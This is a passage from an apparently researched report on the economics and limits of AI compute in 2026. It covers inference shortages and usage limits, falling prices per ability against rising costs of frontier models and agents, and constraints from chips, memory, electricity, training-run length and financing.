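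Epoch AI calls these proxies imperfect, for several reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, or how much longer inputs have become. Providers changed their prices during the period, which affects usage. The comparison also ignores rapid efficiency gains, which let smaller models do work that used to need a large one. These gains reduce demand for models of a given size because smaller ones can replace them, but also increase it by making models of that size more useful.

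Another problem is that the number of tokens processed measures what providers supplied, not what customers wanted. If providers processed ten times as many tokens while capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4 times, the remaining factor of three must have come from something else, such as smaller models, better software or previously idle chips. The tenfold growth is therefore good evidence that usage is rising fast, but weaker evidence that a shortage must follow. It could also understate demand, because it excludes requests that providers turned away.

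The estimate for the longest inputs is also an unreliable guide to agents, because it assumes that the model reads all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. An agent normally works in many short turns, and the model has already processed most of the input at each turn. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), which introduced a SemiAnalysis benchmark built from real coding sessions, found that a system can reuse more than 95% of input from the KV cache. With that much reuse, a turn with 128,000 tokens of input needs new prefill for only about 6,400. The chips could then serve considerably more than 500 million tokens a second if they had enough memory to keep the caches between turns. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi's cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user.

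### The shortage of 2026

Users noticed a shortage well before the world's total supply of chips could have run out. Scientific American reported that in late March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their limits faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on its flat-rate subscriptions.

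OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant, Codex, surged to four million weekly developers. Scientific American presents the closure as another sign of pressure on compute. That is plausible, since video takes a lot of computation, but OpenAI may also be closing Sora because it earns too little.

Flat-rate subscriptions made the shortage more visible. A heavy user of email or online documents costs the provider little more than a light user does. Heim explained that an AI customer who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so a $20 subscription can easily lose money. A provider short of chips can raise prices, limit use or move customers to a smaller model. Heim thought the companies preferred limits to higher prices at the time, though he expected prices to rise eventually.

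Part of the shortage was specific to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced it would double its own limits. A developer must order chips and data centres long before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, because the company would go bankrupt if demand fell short. Anthropic had ordered cautiously, and demand exceeded its forecast.

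The evidence on chip rental prices is weaker. Customers in a hurry pay extra in most markets, so the premium Anthropic paid on short-term contracts shows what the shortage cost Anthropic but only suggests that rental prices rose for everyone.

Serving users can also slow the development of new models, because both use many of the same chips. Axios reported that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. This works only if demand drops at other times. If agents worked through the night, a developer would more often have to choose between serving customers and doing research. A lasting shortage of inference capacity could then delay the first AGI as well as make it expensive to use. But revenue from customers also pays for more chips, so over a few years high demand may speed up research more than it slows it.

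### Why capacity for agents grew faster than raw compute

The supply estimate from May 2026 assumed that arithmetic capacity would determine how fast supply grew in the long run. In November, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. Li combined the index with chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, but its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic only 2.6 times. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

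The two rates can differ because agents depend heavily on memory. When the KV cache already holds nearly all of an agent's input, little prefill remains and decoding takes most of the time, so a chip with faster memory can produce more tokens even if its arithmetic is no faster. Agents also account for a growing share of the work. According to Quilici and colleagues, long sessions with many turns now make up most inference traffic.

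Faster links between chips have a similar effect. If a provider runs Kimi K2.6 on separate servers of eight chips each, every chip has to fetch an eighth of the parameters, or 62.5 gigabytes, for each decoding step. At the GB200's 8 terabytes a second, this takes 7.8 ms. If the provider instead spreads the model across a rack of 72 linked chips, each one fetches only about 7 gigabytes, which takes 0.9 ms. The chips are the same in both cases, but they spend much less time fetching parameters in the rack. This works only if the links are fast, because the chips have to exchange results throughout every step.

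The difference does not always favour inference. A GB300 rack does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack, yet it reads memory at the same speed. Its larger memory can hold more users' caches, but the extra arithmetic does not speed up a workload that is waiting for data. Capacity for agents can grow faster or slower than raw compute, depending on which chips companies buy in a given year.

Memory bandwidth alone would be a poor measure too. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to chips such as Groq's, which have no separate high-bandwidth memory, so a count of that memory would leave them out. These chips keep data on the processor itself and can move it at 150 terabytes a second, roughly 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

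Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. Better links and compressed caches are therefore especially valuable, since they produce more tokens from the same amount of memory.

Even if capacity grew 4.6 times a year, the ratio of usage to capacity would more than double annually if usage grew tenfold. At the capacity growth rate Epoch AI estimated in May, the ratio would almost triple. Providers would have to make up the difference with smaller models and better software, which have so far quickly cut the price of a given ability, or limit use of their largest models by charging more. But the 4.6 figure covers only one year, when many buyers were moving to a new generation of chips, so that growth may not last.

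## Is AI getting cheaper or more expensive to use?

Smaller models and better software keep cutting the price of work that AI can already do, yet bills for the newest models keep rising. Both can happen because the first trend concerns the price of a fixed ability, such as answering a given set of science questions with 75% accuracy, while the second concerns the price of the most demanding task the newest model can do. Suppose inference becomes ten times cheaper in a year, but the best new result takes a hundred times as much of it. Repeating last year's record then costs a tenth of what it did, but setting this year's record costs ten times as much as setting last year's did.

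The price of the newest AI abilities suggests how expensive the first AGI system would be to use. How long it would stay that expensive can be inferred, roughly, from how the price of the same ability changes over time.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025: GPQA-Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, taken from archived web pages. They priced the whole benchmark because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can cost less per token but more per answer.

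They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here t is time in years, and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ measures how price changes each year for a constant score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main results cover only best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

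| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software result rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a factor of 1, which would mean the price stayed the same.

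The share of the fall in price that came from better algorithms can be estimated from open-weight models. Any company can download and host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the chips. Among open models, the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, which explains a factor of 1.4 and leaves 3.2 for algorithms. The equivalent figure for AIME is 3.3. "Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the output of a large one. The estimate also depends on selecting the best-value models. Across all open models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than expected from cheaper hardware alone.

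In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that prices fell faster, by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, much steeper than the average.

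### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell by a factor of 16 to 19 a year in mathematics but only 7 to 10 in games. Gundlach and colleagues also found the fastest fall in mathematics, and their interval for AIME contains Roodman and Bye's mathematics range. They found the slowest fall in software engineering, for which Roodman and Bye had no benchmark.

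How quickly the price of an ability falls also depends on its age. According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a score falls by a factor of 75 a year when a model first reaches it, but by a factor of only 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. An average rate therefore depends on how many newly reached scores it includes. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one rate to scores of all ages, but when they split the GPQA-Diamond results by score, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. The highest scores are usually also the newest, so it is hard to tell whether difficulty or novelty causes the fast decline. If novelty does, the price of the first AGI would probably fall fastest in its first year.

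A third study, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), found a much slower decline. It combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price of a given level of quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Much of the gap probably arises because Zhu's index adjusts prices across the whole market for quality, while the other two studies follow the cheapest models. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months saves far more than one who buys a typical model. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

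All three estimates rely on benchmarks, which can make cheap models look more capable than they are. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly rate shifted by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the headline figure. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. The price of practical work is therefore probably falling by less than a factor of 13 a year, and even the lower end of the MIT range may overstate the decline for long software tasks.

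Prices can also fall because sellers accept losses. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Open models provide a partial check, since a company that only hosts someone else's model has less reason to subsidise it. Prices of the best-value open models also fell more than fourfold a year, so subsidies are unlikely to account for most of the decline.

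### What the newest abilities cost

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on the same three benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year. The newest models were larger and used more tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, the best-value models improved only about half as fast once the regression held price constant, so much of the apparent progress accompanied higher spending. Holding price constant made less difference on the other two benchmarks.

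In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the cost of running AI agents with human wages. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a run by the number of hours a human would need for the same task. An agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a human two hours costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in five minutes.

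The costs come from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. On this chart, a human engineer costs at least $120 an hour, regardless of task length. The agents' curves flatten as the budget rises, so each additional minute of task length costs more than the last. The final column of the table multiplies Ord's hourly figures by the task length.

| Agent | Length of task | Cost per human hour | Cost of one run |
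|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

GPT-5 cost about 24 times as much to run on a task less than three times as long. On the longest tasks in its range, o3 failed half the time and cost nearly three times as much as an engineer.

Ord also compared the models' lowest hourly costs, which ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3. Models that handled longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, both at their cheapest point and at the point where a 10% larger budget bought only a 1% longer horizon. Ord concluded that part of the growth in time horizons came from unsustainable spending by companies, and that practical use would fall further and further behind what the best models could do.

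Ord called this evidence moderate. METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's models, including both models in the table, from those of an older one, o1, and Ord thought the true figures might be several times lower. The chart also covered few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date, so his analysis shows how cost relates to ability more directly than how it changes over time.

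### Does reinforcement learning make AI expensive to run?

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. This might keep costs rising, because longer reasoning adds to the cost of every request, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Another part of the argument is that reinforcement learning improves models little for the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) traces this claim to two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundred times more inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the second slope to be half the first, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference would take 100², or 10,000, times more reinforcement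 learning. The scores themselves imply a smaller but still very expensive multiple of about 4,000, because gaining 60 points at 33 points per hundredfold increase takes about 1.8 such increases.

In its reply, Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning often improves results more cheaply than further reinforcement learning does, at least on tasks the model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning opens up harder tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. But it disputes that the cost will persist. All the models in Ord's hourly-cost analysis were among the best at their release, so the analysis could not show how quickly each ability became cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. After adjusting for the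 higher price per token, Epoch AI estimated that the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

Falling prices are a strong reason to think that high costs won't last. If o3's estimated price of $350 an hour was correct, falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year would bring it down to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. High initial prices would then delay widespread use of a new ability by months, unless those prices started at hundreds or thousands of times the human price.

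The reply mainly shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about the returns to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In another study, one training method produced more than twice the slope of a rival, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise at first, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of its training costs. These points make the figure of 10,000 unreliable, but they do not show that the returns are good.

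### Has AI become more expensive relative to human labour?

A critic directly disputed Ord's hourly figures using METR's records of individual runs. For each model, the critic selected the successful runs on tasks close to the model's time horizon, estimated the cost of their tokens and divided it by the cost of human labour for the same task. The median ratio was about 3%, and it did not rise from older models to newer ones.

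The two analyses differ so much because they divide different costs by the human hours. Ord used the amount METR would have to let the model spend on every task for it to reach a given horizon. The critic used what the model actually spent on tasks of that length. Suppose an agent completes most two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $20 each. The eight-hour successes raise its estimated horizon to, say, two hours, so it needs a budget of $20 per task to reach that horizon. Ord's method gives $20 ÷ 2, or $10 per human hour. But the agent spent $1 per human hour on the two-hour tasks and $2.50 on the eight-hour ones.

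In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The critic found that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much could also create or hide a trend. The critic's measure is better for a company that pays only for the tokens it uses.

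The critic also tested whether high spending was driving the trend. An attempt counted as a success only if the model completed the task and spent less than a fixed fraction of what a human would cost. Even with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, nearly as fast as with no cap. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's claim that rising hourly costs account for much of the progress. The result is still consistent with the simpler finding that the total cost of a task at the horizon rises exponentially, because the cap doubles whenever the length of the task doubles.

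The 3% ratio probably understates the cost of AI somewhat. It leaves out failed runs, and a model may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. At a 50% success rate, a user pays on average for one failure per success. If failures cost the same as successes, the ratio doubles to 6%, and if they cost ten times as much, it reaches 33%. The ratio also excludes the time staff spend checking which runs succeeded. In addition, the critic had to estimate costs from total token counts, assuming half the tokens were input and half output. None of these corrections would by itself make AI as expensive as an engineer on these tasks, but the cost could be much higher in work where mistakes are hard to spot.

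The results also come from software tasks. Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks use the same questions for every model, so the human time needed to answer them stays constant while the cost of a record score rises. The cost of the highest attainable accuracy therefore did increase relative to human labour. Ord's worry fits that case better than the ordinary use of agents.

### Measuring ability at a stated expenditure

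METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that specifies how much an agent may spend, which a time horizon does not. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the human only below that budget. In METR's notation, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the agent's and the human's scores after spending x dollars.

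METR estimated the work behind speed gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR asked two leading contestants how long six of their improvements had taken, and had a language model estimate the effort behind every improvement in the contest, including those six. METR then adjusted the model's estimates to match the contestants' reports. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

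Six AI models then worked on the problem alone, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments. METR rechecked the results and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no progress. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. The contest's maintainer liked some of the models' ideas but rejected others as too closely fitted to the target. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

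The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% gain costs a human $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400. The agents also used their chips wastefully, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of most bills. METR did not test people working with agents, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests leave out newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.

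Even so, the 3% ratio does not carry over to all kinds of work. By the time Opus 4.8 had spent $3,300, its improvements only matched what a human would have produced for the same money. A task with a known solution mainly requires tokens, but research also requires experiments, many of which fail.

Measurements of this kind could settle the dispute between Ord and the critic. METR, or anyone else with access to the models, would have to run successive models on the same tasks at many different budgets and include the cost of failures and experiments. If newer models beat older ones even at a small fraction of the human cost, the critic is right that progress does not depend on high spending, but if they do so only at budgets near or above the human cost, Ord is right. Once agents outperform humans at every budget, the two curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value,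 but METR notes that researchers could still compare what each side spends to reach the same score. The measurements would not settle the argument about the returns to reinforcement learning, which depends on how much compute developers put into training.

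## How long can computing power keep growing this fast?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about threefold a year. The runs can keep outgrowing the stock only by taking a larger share of it, so the present trend must eventually end. Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute* that it could not last long.

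Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a feasibility study that Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolated the trends to the end of the decade. It projected that the largest run of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of the study, on a cluster costing about $200 billion. Installed capacity would grow only 2.3 times a year, but both trends could continue for a while because a single frontier run occupied 2.5% of the world's installed capacity. If the compute per frontier run grows 4.5 times a year, that share nearly doubles annually and reaches 100% in about five and a half years.

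The study found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It listed investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might change. Developers need chips for experiments and for serving users as well as for training, so they would run short long before one training run filled every data centre.

### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

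Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole companies. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which the analysis converts into the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. The analysis concludes that the two companies used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute.

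If the companies' compute grows by a factor of g a year and the world's by a factor of w, their share after t years is:

share = starting share × (g ÷ w)^t

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. At those rates, if OpenAI held 20% of the world's compute, its share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five.

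The world's stock of computing power may now be growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the amount added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 in 2023. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of the total stock, which includes older chips, will converge to that rate. At 2.5 times a year, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of which arrived in 2025, would grow by a factor of 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027.

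The table shows when the leading companies would need every AI chip in the world if their compute kept growing fourfold a year. You put the combined share of the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) at less than half, so the table assumes 45%.

| Companies | Share at end of 2025 | World growth per year | Share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
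| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3 times | mid-2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 2.5 times | mid-2029 |
| Five largest developers | 45% | 3 times | late 2028 |
| Five largest developers | 45% | 2.5 times | autumn 2027 |

These dates are outer limits, because other users will not give up all their chips. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs much of its own to choose which posts and ads users see. Still, some compute is moving between companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

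Once the leading developers have taken what computing power they can from others, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The researcher You calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double each year. If chips deliver 1.35 times more compute per dollar annually, spending would have to roughly triple each year in the long run. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 8% of world output. The researcher thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

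You expects slower growth at that point but sees "no reason to expect a progress 'wall' in 2029". If yearly additions to the world's stock of compute grow 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027, and spending then stays flat while chips keep improving at the same rate, the stock would still grow by 82% in 2028, 61% in 2029 and 51% in 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. These rates are far below fourfold a year, but developers would still have more than four times as much compute at the end of 2030 as three years earlier.

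### Chip output, packaging and memory

Chip production already limits growth. An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step that joins them on a common base. A shortage of any one holds up the finished product. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, which Asianet Newsable summarised in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, lists packaging and memory among the shortages slowing data centre growth. The hourly price of renting chips rose, according to You, by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that the shortage extended well beyond Anthropic.

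Still, most of the recent growth in computing power comes from increased spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and compute per dollar has been improving by about 35% a year. Together, these would multiply computing power by about 2.3 each year (1.7 × 1.35), close to the observed 2.5. Spending more would probably have bought somewhat more chips and also raised prices, but these figures don't show how much of the extra money would have gone to each.

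Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of TPUs rose by only 65%, so the average chip shipped was about 21% more powerful.

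### Are chips still improving?

If chips stopped improving, the factor of 1.35 would disappear and compute could grow only through more spending. Dettmers argues that they essentially have. The resources needed to move data to a chip's arithmetic units grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with moving data. Memory therefore takes up almost all the area of a modern chip. Designers could easily add more arithmetic units, but these would have no data to work on.

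Dettmers believes that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. Dettmers's research on number formats suggests that the gains from using fewer bits are nearly exhausted and that any further change will improve either speed or memory use at the expense of the other.

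Dan Fu replies that developers underuse the chips they already have. According to Together AI, Fu says that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20% of the chips' rated speed, and that inference often achieves less than 10%. Fu adds that current models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest large clusters.

The 20% figure is accurate but easy to misread. Nesov quotes Meta's announcement that each H100 performed 390 trillion operations a second while training Llama 4 Behemoth in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 20% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed of about 1,980 trillion, but 39% of its 16-bit rating of 989 trillion, which is ordinary for a large run. Meta's engineers therefore gained little or no speed by switching to 8-bit.

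If a developer achieved 40% of the rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, its chips would do twice as much useful work. Moving to 4-bit arithmetic on newer chips could double that again, but the combined fourfold gain would still be less than one year of growth at the recent fivefold rate. The tenfold gain that Fu expects would require 4-bit arithmetic at 100% of the rated speed, unless engineers also redesigned the models.

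Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects even more from such redesigns. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that engineers can combine many twofold improvements into a hundredfold one by designing models, software and chips together. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's chips. But gains from better model design count as algorithmic progress, which forecasts of effective compute already include at about threefold a year. Adding Patel's hundredfold to those forecasts would count some gains twice.

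Fu's inference figure partly supports Dettmers's argument, since it largely reflects time spent waiting for memory during decoding. When the two met on *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, Dettmers again stressed memory movement, while Fu stressed the performance that better software could recover. Both can be right, because Dettmers is mainly predicting what future chips can do, while Fu is describing how poorly developers use current ones.

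The evidence suggests that performance per dollar kept improving after 2018, contrary to the claim that it peaked that year. According to sales data from Epoch AI, Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost $12,000, and the H100, released in 2022, cost $25,000. The H100 does 3.2 times as much arithmetic at the same precision for 2.1 times the price, which is about 50% more performance per dollar. Across many chips, Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.35 a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.47).

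The evidence better supports Dettmers's claim about where the gains come from. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) found that improvements in performance have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use. The A100 is rated at 400 watts and the H100 at 700, according to Epoch AI's data. The B300, the chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks, also fits the argument, since it improved arithmetic speed but not memory speed.

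Faster memory and better links between chips have helped the capacity to run agents grow faster than raw compute. Nvidia's Rubin will be the first good test of Dettmers's prediction that rack-level gains will run out by the end of 2027. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, modelled the limit on how small transistors can get and predicted that GPU performance would plateau between 2027 and 2035.

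Even if Dettmers is right, the slowdown would be limited. If price-performance stopped improving but spending kept rising as before, additions of compute would grow by a factor of about 1.85 a year instead of 2.5.

### Electricity and construction

OpenAI's disclosure implies that each H100-equivalent needs about 1.1 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, the 16 million probably running at the end of 2025 would have drawn about 18 gigawatts at full load. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which puts the worldwide draw in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use.

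In each of the past two years, OpenAI's power capacity tripled and its compute quadrupled, so compute per watt rose by about a third each year. If that continues, multiplying compute by 2.5 each year would require multiplying power by about 1.9.

The International Energy Agency expects much less. It projects that the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase. AI's share is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or 43 gigawatts of continuous power. At a growth rate of 1.9 times a year, AI would use up that share around the end of 2027, or some months later if data centres run below full load.

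Either the agency's projection is too low or the growth of compute will slow well before 2030. The projection reflects current policies, not a physical limit. But the agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and some will never be built. *AI in 2030* presents electricity as a smaller obstacle, though its figures for AI's share of world electricity demand in 2030 range from 1.2% to over 2%.

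Building individual sites has not yet limited growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year. The largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, needs 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, and *AI in 2030* forecasts that they will do so more often because no single grid connection would be large enough.

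Installing the chips takes up little of the time needed to build a data center. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips into use in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of the year. Finding a site with a large power connection, getting permits and putting up the buildings takes much longer, so most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction or contract. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis described the American build-out for 2027 as "largely locked in". It considered 2028 less secure and named a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk.

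OpenAI's own plans already imply some slowing. It forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. In You's example of 12 gigawatts, power would grow 2.5 times a year and, with the same gains in efficiency, compute would grow about 3.3 times a year.

### Why longer training runs stop paying

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Multiplied by the largest site's growth of 3.3 times a year, this gives 4.6 times a year, which accounts for nearly all of the recent growth in training compute.

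Long runs have a hidden cost. A developer that starts early commits itself to the chips and algorithms of that date, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, and let L be the length of the run in years. More time adds compute in proportion to L, but starting L years earlier means less efficient methods. The effective compute is then proportional to:

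L × e^(−rL)

Here r is the combined rate of improvement in hardware and algorithms. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so r = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.4. The expression is largest when L = 1 ÷ r, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
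|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

If run lengths keep following their trend, the largest training runs would reach the optimal length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But developers may have reason to keep runs shorter than that, because the table shows that a six-month run yields only 6% less effective compute than the optimum and uses 30% less chip time. If the largest runs of 2026 last about three months, as Nesov assumed, extending them to the optimum would nearly triple the raw operations but raise effective compute by only half.

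This simple model assumes that a developer cannot change its methods during a run, whereas Epoch AI thinks engineers could add newly bought chips partway through. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the best run length further. If run lengths stop growing and nothing makes up for it, the yearly increase in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then exhaust their share of the world's supply sooner.

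### Who will pay for the chips

A developer whose revenue is growing quickly still has to finance its computing power before that revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

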